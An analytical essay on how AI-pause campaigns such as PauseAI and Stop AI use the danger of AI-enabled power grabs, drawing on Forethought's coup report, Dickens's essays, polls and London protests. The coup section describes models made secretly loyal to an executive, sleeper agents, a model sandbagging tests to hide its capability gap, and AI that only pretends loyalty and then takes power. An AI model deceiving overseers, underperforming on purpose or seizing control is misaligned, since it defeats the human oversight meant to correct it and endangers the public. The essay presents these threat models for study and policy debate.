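# How PauseAI and other slowdown campaigners use the risk of AI-enabled power grabs to argue for a pause

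## The campaigns for a pause and the danger of AI-enabled power grabs

PauseAI, Stop AI and allied groups campaign for governments to pause the development of AI more powerful than today's until stated conditions are met. Most want an international treaty to impose the pause. The campaigners worry less about current chatbots than about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, are trying to build it. Most of the campaigners act mainly out of fear that AI will escape human control and cause human extinction. Many also warn that a small group of people could use AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. They propose the pause as a remedy for both dangers.

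### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He now chairs the board, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, previously ran the French chapter, as the group noted in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. PauseAI lobbies, recruits and holds legal protests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) that hundreds of people joined a march for a pause that PauseAI's British chapter organised in London in November 2026.

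PauseAI publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. Its leaders openly describe the pause as a means to an end. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that the goal is to prevent catastrophe and that they would back a better way to do that if one emerged, but that a movement needs a single clear demand to organise around.

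PauseAI US is a separate organisation, with Holly Elmore as executive director. The global group's website lists it among the national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes call it a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, so neither Elmore nor Fournes speaks for the other.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow, according to the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026). Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances of company offices and chained doors shut. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, faced 14 days in jail in August 2026, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes. In November, the group expelled Kirchner after he struck Matthew Hall, known as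 Yakko, whom members had elected leader that autumn.

Stop AI goes well beyond a pause and calls for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. It also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so no result could justify lifting the ban. The group would restrict membership of a new federal AI agency to people who believe that controlling AGI is impossible. It also proposes an eventual ceiling of 10¹² arithmetic operations for training any neural network. It compares this ceiling to the power of IBM's Watson computer, which confuses a total number of operations with a speed. A laptop can perform 10¹² operations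 in seconds, and a ceiling that low would outlaw almost every neural network in practical use.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, published an open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories asked companies to pause. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded, drafts policy and briefs politicians. Evitable, AI researcher David Krueger's non-profit, is a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest planned for 20 October 2026. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with teachers' and actors' unions and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

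### What would end PauseAI's pause

According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have the powerful systems "under democratic control". Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal.

In a longer proposal, PauseAI (2024) set the limit at GPT-4. Without a guarantee of safety, nobody could train a general model with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than 10²⁵ training operations, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4's. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) kept the first two tests but replaced the comparison with GPT-4 by an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The ban exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency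 would approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a much lower threshold, which PauseAI suggests setting at a billion parameters. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once, but it also wants a treaty because it does not expect any country to hold back for long while others race.

The thresholds are out of date because the leading models of late 2026 are well past GPT-4. As written, the rule would stop companies from training even replacements for the products they already sell, unless they could guarantee safety.

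The second condition, democratic control, is separate from the risk of accidents. Suppose researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and can prove that they have. A company could then own a superintelligence that does exactly what its chief executive asks. The pause would continue because the AI, though safe in the engineering sense, would not be under democratic control. PauseAI itself says that even controllable, safe AI would need "strong democratic control" before anyone could build it, because it considers a superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to hold.

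The group is much less clear about what would count as democratic control. For safety it proposes evaluations and an agency to run them, but for democracy neither the FAQ nor the proposal names a test or a body that would decide. The words "or country" seem to call for some kind of international control, because even an elected government would fail the condition if it had the only superintelligence in the world. The wording also varies. When da Rui and Fournes state PauseAI's ultimate goal, they write of keeping superintelligent systems "safe and under control". This leaves out the word "democratic", so a dictator could meet the standard.

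### How AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed case for worrying about AI-enabled power grabs comes from outside the pause movement, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

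Today, a president who wants to shut down a legislature that keeps blocking him needs officers to pass on the order, troops to surround the building, and officials willing to keep running the country afterwards.

A president trying to seize power would not need to win people's cooperation if he had an AI workforce openly loyal to him. If robots had replaced the troops and their developers had trained them to obey the president as commander-in-chief, they would carry out his orders. This loyalty could arise without anyone planning it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state, but no one settles which takes priority when the two conflict. After the coup, loyal AI in the ministries would keep the government running, and a general strike would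 have less force because AI could do the strikers' work.

AI systems' loyalties can also be secret, and then the president may be the victim. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely culprit. Planting a hidden loyalty in a prominent model today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems do the research themselves, an executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them ends up in the army's robots. An inspection when the army buys them may come too late, and the inspectors may have weaker AI than the company. The robots could then surround the legislature on the orders of an unelected chief executive. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but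 the report concedes that the deception possible when it was written was basic and easy to discover.

Exclusive access to superhuman AI could enable a president to seize power even if the army has not automated. If his AI were far better than anyone else's at weapons design, he could secretly build a private drone force in automated factories. He could also use superhuman hacking to take over any autonomous weapons the military does have. He would not have to control every military unit, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. He might not need force at all if AI advice on strategy and propaganda won him majorities so large that the legislature could no longer check his power.

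Forethought gives two sets of reasons why access might become this narrow. Rising costs, self-accelerating research or a government merger could leave very few frontier projects, perhaps one. Inside each project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, while bosses exempt themselves from the restrictions they place on everyone else. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up its own development. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests to hide the gap from outsiders.

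All of this concerns AI much more capable than any that existed when the three researchers wrote, and loyal workforces and secret loyalties also require armies and governments to deploy such systems widely. The argument rests on scenarios and on what made past coups succeed or fail. These are good grounds for thinking such a coup could work, but much weaker grounds for estimating how likely one is.

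They recommend safeguards and oversight. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, bring in independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, and keep even senior executives from using versions without guardrails. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Dangerous capabilities should be shared among several trusted groups, including auditors and legislators from all the major parties. They do not recommend slowing down or pausing. The closest proposal is regulation that would make companies seek approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. Another suggestion, to support frontier AI development in more than one country, directly conflicts with a pause. Forethought believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk to "very low levels" if work on them begins at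 once. A campaigner who cites the report in favour of a pause therefore uses its account of the risk but proposes a different remedy, although Davidson has remarked elsewhere that the risk of coups might persuade people to slow down.

### Machines, plotters and slow decline

Talk of AI and power can refer to three quite different dangers. The first is that AI itself seizes power. A misaligned system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and escapes control, leaving no human in power. The second is that people use AI to seize power, which can happen even if the system is perfectly aligned with the person using it. The third is what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which nobody seizes power but humans lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that made governments and companies need them. Forethought compares one such mechanism to the "resource curse" of countries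 that live off natural resources. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to answer to its citizens or care whether they prosper.

A remedy for one of these dangers can be useless against another. Solving alignment would deal with rogue AI, but it could make a coup easier, since a plotter wants soldiers who obey. Looking for plotters would not stop a slow decline that nobody plotted. The dangers can also overlap. Forethought points out that a would-be ruler might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose power to them.

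Campaigners often blur the difference between an AI seizing power and a person using AI to seize it. Stop AI warns that AGI could "permanently destroy democracy" and that people in China and Russia do not want to live under an "AI dictatorship", but never makes clear whether the dictator would be an AI or the person who owns it. Da Rui and Fournes are more careful. They complain that AI companies underestimate how hard alignment is, and list gradual disempowerment and concentration of power as other risks the companies worry too little about.

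WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August 2026 petition to the European Union, shows a problem that can arise when campaigners blur loss of control with concentration of power. Its case for signing begins with a Meta AI that hacked a real company, an example of loss of control, and within a few lines turns to the handful of tech billionaires racing to make AI more powerful. The petition calls for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. This is a sensible response to the hacking, but a company that passed the evaluation would still belong to its billionaire. The petition addresses that mainly through a vaguer demand, that transformative AI should be a common good and not a source of profit for investors.

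## What the campaigns say about concentrated power, and how it ranks beside extinction

PauseAI and Stop AI both warn about concentrated power, but their main argument for halting AI is that it could kill everyone. When campaigners work with unions, churches or environmentalists, concentrated power often comes first. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which PauseAI signed, has a section on concentrated power and never mentions extinction.

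### The pause groups' own case

PauseAI summarizes its web page on the risks of AI by saying that AI "threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species". Democracy comes first in that list but gets much less attention in the rest of the site's index. In March 2026, the index listed pages on the extinction risk of superintelligence, concrete scenarios for extinction, and why an AI takeover is likely, as well as a list of researchers' estimates of the odds. It also listed separate pages on hacking and the environment, but no page title mentioned concentrated power.

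PauseAI's FAQ has the same gap. It addresses how likely superintelligence is to cause outcomes such as human extinction, and whether AI companies promote that fear to manipulate people, but none of its questions is about who would hold power if the technology turned out to be safe. When PauseAI describes its work as reducing the risks of AI, extinction is the only risk it names. An early PauseAI flyer also relied on warnings of existential risk from people including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

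PauseAI's central demand does address power, because it includes a condition of democratic control. Coffey (2024), a newsletter writer, quoted that condition as early as December 2024, so for about two years PauseAI has asked for something that its extinction argument does not explain.

PauseAI's 2026 campaign *AI is not just coming for your job* begins with the lawyers, designers and drivers whose work AI companies hope to automate. The group then asks what society will look like when those people no longer have "a seat at the table". This is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, but PauseAI does not develop it. The campaign moves on to AI systems that decide who gets a loan or bail, with nobody accountable for the result, then to systems more capable than humans in every domain, and finally to extinction.

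PauseAI mentions concentrated power in only one phrase here. It objects to companies releasing systems that could transform the economy, public information and "the balance of power" unless they first show their work. Taken literally, this would allow a company that did show its work to reshape the balance of power. The demand itself has the same weakness, because PauseAI asks for a pause until developers prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and leaves out the democratic control it requires elsewhere.

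Stop AI also puts extinction first. Its warning that AGI could destroy democracy comes later, next to the prediction that AGI will take most jobs. Stop AI complains that AI companies readily admit the risks to human survival and jobs but are slower to admit the risk to democracy. This may help explain the order, because Stop AI relies heavily on what the companies concede and has less to quote about democracy.

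ControlAI warns on its campaign page that superintelligence would be more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it. This warning is about power held by the AI itself. One of the campaign's supporters, the former British defence secretary Lord Browne, is quoted as saying that every breakthrough technology reshapes the human balance of power, but he goes straight on to risks that could be "catastrophic—even existential".

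### Broader coalitions

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) already opposed AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, "including via power concentration". The institute's language was blunter by 2026, when it announced the declaration with a warning that AI systems would eliminate jobs and concentrate extraordinary power within "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

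Campaigners drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in New Orleans in January 2026, and the institute published it in March. Six of its 33 principles come under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power", and four of those are about the economy. Signatories oppose AI monopolies, want the wealth from AI shared broadly, reject bailouts and regulatory exemptions for AI companies, and want developers to work on real problems. Under the other two, which are more political, decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life need democratic support and should not be made by corporate or government decree, and AI development must avoid lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer change. An AI-enabled coup would violate both of these principles, but neither describes how AI could make a coup easier.

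The declaration puts its ban on superintelligence under another heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge". The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Neither condition limits who could own the superintelligence. If a single company convinced both the scientists and the public, the ban would end, and the signatories would have to rely on their general principles against monopoly and unilateral decisions. PauseAI's requirement of democratic control is stricter, at least as written.

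The individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. People with such different politics can agree that a few AI companies have too much power even if they disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Some vagueness about power probably helps too, because a union leader can sign out of concern for wages and a conservative broadcaster out of concern about censorship, without either having to consider a coup by robot soldiers.

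WeMove Europe raises the issue of power in the title of its August petition by complaining about "tech billionaires", but as in the declaration, the complaint is only loosely connected to the demand for a pause.

### The London marches of 2026

Pull The Plug, a British campaign against big technology companies' control over AI, marched through London with PauseAI and Mad Youth Organise on 28 February. Power was prominent in the organisers' joint demands. They wanted AI made safe and "democratically controlled by the public", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). They asked the government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and to support a global pause on frontier research. The news site Real Media described the march as a protest against the unregulated use of AI by governments as well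 as corporations.

PauseAI's website described the same march in one line, as a demand that the chief executives of AI companies publicly back a pause, with nothing about citizens' assemblies or democratic control. It also gives a figure of about 500 marchers, which is probably too high. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put peak attendance at 300, and Pull The Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including an assembly after the march. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

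Two marchers gave very different accounts of the protest. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the environmental group wrote that she had marched as a mother and a creative worker who relies on technology for her job. She remembered "thousands" of people and a thoughtful mood, and she did not object to the demand, writing, "We were asking for a pause." *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* criticised the "doomer" speeches about AGI. It argued that speakers who stressed how transformative AI could be were repeating the industry's hype, and that their message was the worst possible basis for a popular front.

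PauseAI organised the march of 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that around 1,000 people attended and that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date, while Anadolu Agency put the turnout in the hundreds. The organisers wanted a moratorium on advanced AI until verifiable safety measures and democratic controls were in place. One of the two conditions for ending the moratorium therefore concerned power, as in PauseAI's standing demand.

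Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. This march focused on power. In Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organisers said they wanted to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and that governments and technology companies should not make the decisions alone. Their concerns included surveillance, misinformation, the theft of copyrighted work and environmental damage, and they said that women, racialised people and trans people were already suffering real consequences. They called for democratic oversight and regulation. The sign-up page does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a pause.

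On the street, Mills saw giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but also placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", which is much closer to PauseAI's message. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a Telugu-language report, also describes protesters' fears about lost jobs, growing inequality and the influence of machines over people's lives, and their anger at the decisions big companies make in the name of technology.

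Pull The Plug and Forethought both worry about unaccountable power, but Pull The Plug objects to the power companies already have through products on sale, while Forethought worries about what a president or chief executive could do with AI far more capable than today's. A pause on new frontier models would address Forethought's worry but do little for a marcher who objects to surveillance with existing software. Pull The Plug does not offer a pause as the remedy.

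### Why extinction stays first

David Krueger of Evitable thinks rule by a few people would probably be a passing stage before humans lose control altogether. If he is right, campaigners have little reason to make it their top concern. A small ruling group that hands its army and ministries to AI still has to control systems more capable than its own members. If it has rivals, it will also be under pressure to hand over more, because a general who insists on approving every order will lose to one who does not. The group would then lose its own power to the AI systems.

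This depends on alignment remaining unsolved or on competition forcing the rulers to give up control, and neither is inevitable. A group with reliably obedient AI and no serious rival might stay in power for a very long time. Krueger's ranking is therefore least convincing in the case that matters most to people who worry about power grabs, where alignment has been solved and one group is far ahead.

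The extinction argument also suits a campaign for a treaty. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the American and Chinese governments both lose by building it, whoever finishes first. But a president who fears only that someone will use AI to dominate the world may decide to build it first, so warnings about decisive power could encourage some governments to join the race PauseAI wants to stop.

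Tom Davidson of Forethought has suggested that the risk of coups might win a slowdown where evidence of misaligned AI does not. A senator who dismisses the idea that a machine will develop goals of its own can still understand what a president could do with an army that never refuses an order. A coup would also take power from her, and from judges, generals, allied governments and the owners of smaller AI companies, many of whom are in a position to try to prevent one.

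But a senator who accepts Davidson's warning might support only the remedies Forethought proposes, such as audits and stricter rules on buying military AI, and think she had dealt with the problem. A campaigner who wants a pause would then have to persuade her that these safeguards are not enough. That is easier to argue when the risk is extinction, because PauseAI can say that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

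PauseAI's supporters also disagree about recruiting people who care more about jobs than about extinction. PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants to pause frontier training, whatever the reason. Its community includes artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries. The global group has also broadened its recruiting with its jobs campaign, for which it is seeking allies in unions, student groups, parents' associations and the creative industries.

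New allies are obviously attractive to a movement that could gather only a few dozen people in the summer of 2025, but those allies may not get what they came for. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal, and existing AI is already good enough to threaten many jobs. An illustrator who joined to protect her livelihood would gain little from a halt to more powerful models. She might leave when she realised this, or press the group to demand something else. A campaign about concentrated power could have a similar problem with people who mainly object to the size of today's technology companies.

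Transformer notes that movements against AI often fall into two camps, one concerned about existential threats and the other about immediate harms. Both camps care about concentrated power, so it may unite them better than jobs would. The February demands are some evidence for this, since the two camps agreed on democratic control and a global pause in the same statement, though the blogger in the crowd was unimpressed.

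### Which appeal persuades more people

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online in February about the ideas in the declaration. On several subjects, respondents chose between two opposing statements, which allows a rough comparison. 77% said that AI must stay under human control, while 11% preferred to give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16% thought that concentration is natural and that policy should not punish size. The majority against monopolies was the smallest among the five pairs in the institute's summary.

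The eight-point gap supports only weak conclusions. Voters who dislike antitrust law could reasonably reject the statement about monopolies, while few people object on political grounds to humans staying in control of machines. The institute is also a campaigning organisation, and the wording of the pairs favoured its side. In the broadest pair, 80 per cent of voters chose a future with humans in charge, children protected and strong privacy rights over one with fast progress and few heavy rules.

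Voters also agreed, by 69% to 9%, that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. The 69% matches the figure for monopolies by coincidence and does not show that the two appeals are equally popular. Voters rated the superintelligence statement by itself rather than choosing between it and a competing one. That statement did not mention extinction, and the one about monopolies did not mention coups or dictators.

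The Future of Life Institute's poll also measured what voters already thought, but campaigners need to know which arguments change minds. A pollster could test this by showing one random group of voters the case for a pause based on extinction, a second group the case based on power grabs, and a third group neither, then asking all three the same question about whether to pause AI. The institute did not run that experiment, so PauseAI cannot tell from the poll which argument to lead with.

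The growth of PauseAI's British chapter is better evidence that fear of extinction can recruit people. Two people came to the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). This followed news that rogue AI agents had hacked companies, and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, said the message had suddenly clicked.

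Signing up takes little effort, and at most a small fraction of those people were among the roughly 1,000 who marched in November. Still, the surge suggests that the public will respond to evidence of misaligned AI. It doesn't show that fear of extinction motivates people more than fear of a coup, because the September news was all about machines out of control. The public has not yet had a comparable scandal about power to react to, such as the discovery that a chief executive had made his company's models secretly loyal to him.

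## The argument from concentrated power to a pause, step by step

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on his own website, has made the fullest case that concentrated power is a reason to pause. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026), he assumes that researchers have solved alignment and still argues for a pause. He uses "post-alignment problems" to mean the other existential dangers that AI may bring, including AI-enabled coups, gradual concentration of power, misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. By "existential" he means a permanent loss of most of the good the future could have held, so a dictatorship that never ended would count even if nobody died.

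His argument about power has five premises:

1. Solving alignment would not settle who controls superintelligence.
2. An aligned superintelligence must either be corrigible, meaning that it obeys the people in charge of it and lets them change its goals, or have fixed values.
3. If it is corrigible, the first person to control it could take over the world. If its values are fixed, its designers have to get them right first time.
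4. People therefore need to solve power concentration before anyone builds superintelligence.
5. A pause would give them more time to do so, and more time for every other post-alignment problem as well.

Dickens's conclusion is more cautious than his title. He calls a pause the most important response but grants that campaigning for one may not be the most cost-effective option. He claims only that no other option looks clearly better.

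### Who controls an aligned superintelligence

In a companion essay, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Dickens imagines that DARPA, the American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the AI defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA refuses. Citizens keep their rights only as long as the head of the programme chooses to respect them. *alignment is not all you need* uses an economic argument to reach a similar conclusion. Industrial machines made workers more productive, but advanced AI might replace workers, so whoever controlled it would control most of what the world can produce.

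One reader replied to Dickens that DARPA would probably hand its AI to the government, and that officials would step in before it became so powerful. The reader also pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer did not take over the world with the atomic bomb. That comparison is weak because Oppenheimer could not have dropped a bomb without aircrews, who answered to the army, whereas a superintelligence that could fight by itself would need no crews. Officials might well step in, but control would then pass to the president, who may be the person to worry about. The reader added that more than 95% of people are not American and would have no say in what happened next.

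The first premise depends on one project getting far ahead. Dickens concedes that democracy could survive if AI improved slowly, many people had it at every stage, and no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. He thinks it would be extremely risky to count on this while companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. That seems right, but it makes the premise a claim about a serious risk rather than a certainty.

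Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting or breaking a rule, in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Aguirre points out that these safeguards do nothing about concentration of power, because it comes from customers using the systems in permitted ways that make money for the companies. A model that refused every terrorist's request for help with a bomb could still replace the staff of half the firms in a country, with the income going to its owner.

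Aguirre's argument works well for this slow, commercial kind of concentration but less well for coups, because a developer could train an AI to refuse a president's order to surround the legislature. Forethought recommends such training, but whether it would hold up in a superintelligence depends on the next two premises.

### Obedient AI or fixed values

An AI that always refuses to help with a coup is not fully corrigible. The safeguard works only if the AI's owner cannot turn it off, but then nobody can fix it if the designers got it wrong. Dickens gives the example of a permanent instruction to protect liberal democracy, which he expects would have severe unintended consequences. The instruction might also stop people from ever adopting a better form of government. The AI would have to decide whether a government that postpones an election during a war is protecting democracy or ending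 it, and no court could overrule its decision.

Some people hope to put these questions off by building a corrigible superintelligence and then using its advice during a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Dickens answers that the reflection would need impartial rulers from the first day, before the AI had given any advice, or someone would take control of the AI and end the reflection.

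One reader called the choice between corrigibility and fixed values a false dichotomy. They proposed an AI that refuses to help with power grabs but accepts changes to its values when many stakeholders approve them through a legitimate process. Society could then keep correcting the AI without letting a small group use it to seize power. The reader thought this could let humanity deal with the problems as they arise, without a pause, but still supported a pause or a significant slowdown.

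Dickens replied that if designers fix even one of an AI's values, they need to understand the consequences very well, because they can never undo it. Nobody knows how to give an AI the instruction "don't let people do power grabs, but be fully corrigible in every other way". He also cited Max Harms, who argues for training AI to be corrigible and nothing else, partly because narrowly failing at that would do less harm than narrowly failing to give it the right values.

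The reader's argument is logically stronger than Dickens's. Many constitutions already work in the proposed way, since a large majority can change almost anything but a president cannot do so alone. Dickens's reply shows that such an AI would be hard to build, which is a weaker claim than his second premise. The AI would need to recognise whether a process was legitimate. A legislature might vote for a change while troops stood outside, or after the president had replaced half its members. The developer would also have to choose this design, and an executive who wanted power would choose another. Dickens suggests laws that make training public and open to audit, but admits that it isn't obvious how they would work or who would enforce them.

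A reader of the companion essay suggested leaving the design to AI. A company would build a corrigible AI researcher, keep it in-house, and order it to create a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to stop. Another commenter objected that this only passes the problem to the AI researcher, which people would then have to trust as well. They would also have to trust the people in charge of the researcher, who in the meantime would own a brilliant and completely obedient AI.

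The second premise is therefore false as Dickens states it, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. A safe middle design may exist, but no one has found it yet, and a company that builds superintelligence before then will have to settle for something worse. Finding that design would also give a pause a more definite purpose than most campaigners give it. An AI that only a broad, legitimate process could alter would be one way to meet PauseAI's condition of democratic control, which PauseAI does not define.

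### A struggle over who is in the room

Another reader thought the remaining problem was political rather than a deep puzzle. If a superintelligence does what some person would want on reflection, it will look after animals if that person cares about them, and share out power if that person dislikes dictatorship. In this reader's view, that solves every problem on Dickens's list from that person's point of view. The remaining task is to make sure the right people are present when somebody first switches the AI on, which is a matter of bargaining and power struggles.

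Dickens found the steps reasonable and admitted he had overlooked one solution to all his problems, which is for a good person to acquire absolute power. But he saw basically no chance of good people winning that struggle, because power-hungry people would get there first. The reader then explained that they had never meant the problem was easy. They compared it to getting the right person elected president, but with far more at stake, and thought it might be hard enough to need a pause.

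Dickens offers no evidence for putting the chance so low, and people have occasionally given up great power they could have kept. Still, those who most want to control a superintelligence will try hardest to do so, and nobody should want to rely on the character of whoever succeeds.

If this argument is right, a pause would be useful because it would give people outside the leadership of governments and companies time to bargain while those institutions still depend on their cooperation, rather than because it would give researchers time to solve a technical problem. A president or chief executive could use the same years to strengthen their own position, so who gains from a delay depends on who organises during it.

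### Pausing now or later

A third reader agreed with Dickens that post-alignment problems are a reason to prepare for a pause, but would put more emphasis on avoiding concentrated power and would wait to pause until AI can significantly speed up work on those problems. Tom Davidson of Forethought defended a similar view in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026). He guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good if it came when AI was capable enough to help, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He also worries that if an early pause produced nothing useful, people might refuse to try again. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4. He called his views very tentative, and he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

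The participant he was answering asked why there could be only one pause. The first could create the institutions and the precedent for a second. It could also give researchers time to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy, which are hard to train because nobody can quickly check the answers. Otherwise, a later pause might begin with AI systems that are very good at mathematics and persuasion but little help in deciding how they should be governed.

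Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that waiting would make a pause harder to get. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled humans would be worth a fortune, so companies would lobby harder to continue. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up AI development, probably by more, because progress in development is easier to measure. If one person in a garage with the latest model can make a breakthrough that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to detect the work. Society may also have changed so much by then that plans made today no longer work. But he expects people to turn against AI if it takes their jobs, and he hopes this will make a pause much easier.

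Caleb P., commenting as calebp on one of Dickens's earlier essays, pointed out that stopping at human level would probably still reduce the danger of misaligned AI compared with continuing to superintelligence. People would have a better chance of controlling such systems and could collect evidence about how they behave. But stopping there is much less reassuring about the risk of power grabs, because AI that can help a government department draft safeguards may also be able to help a minister get round them. Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in *New 80k problem profile* that power might become dangerously concentrated before anyone builds superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover AGI and begin fairly soon.

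The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Dickens notes that by the time governments are ready to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". Anyone who wants a treaty in two years has to start campaigning for it now.

### What the arithmetic requires

The fifth premise is Dickens's view that a pause, however difficult, would be easier to achieve than separate solutions to every post-alignment problem in a short time. He gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. If there are five problems and humanity has an independent 80% chance of solving each in time, the chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

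| What people do | Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 80% | 33% |
| Work on one problem | 95% for one, 80% for four | 39% |
| Achieve a pause | 95% | 77% |

The work on one problem adds about 6 percentage points and the pause adds about 45. But a campaign for a pause may fail, while in the example the work on one problem is certain to succeed. Campaigning is therefore the better use of the same money and people only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 14 percentage points, because 14% of 45 is roughly 6. If a pause had a 20% chance of happening without the campaign, the threshold would fall to about 11 points, because the work on one problem would add nothing if a pause happened.

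Nobody knows whether a campaign could do that. A volunteer from Arizona wrote under Dickens's essay that more than 50 people were lobbying Congress for a ban on the same day, and that the volunteer's own congressman already quietly supported one. Quiet support from one House member is still far short of a treaty with China. The campaign also needs people who are good at campaigning. Tax Geek, a commenter who studies inequality and power concentration, wrote under *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) that they wanted a global pause but had no idea what they personally could do to bring it about.

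The result depends heavily on how much a pause would help. If a pause raised each chance only to 85%, the chance of solving all five would be 44%, and the campaign would have to add about 53 percentage points. Dickens himself thinks some post-alignment problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made depressingly little progress in 300 years. If so, another ten years may not help much.

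The assumption that the five problems are independent matters even more. If one thing decided all five, such as whether governments can oversee AI companies at all, the chance of solving them all would be 80%. Work on oversight that raised it to 95% would then achieve everything the pause would, and campaigning for a pause would have to be certain of success just to match it. Hadshar suggests a remedy of this kind for the various routes to concentrated power, which is to make public who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. It would do little for animals or for AI systems' welfare, so it covers only part of Dickens's list.

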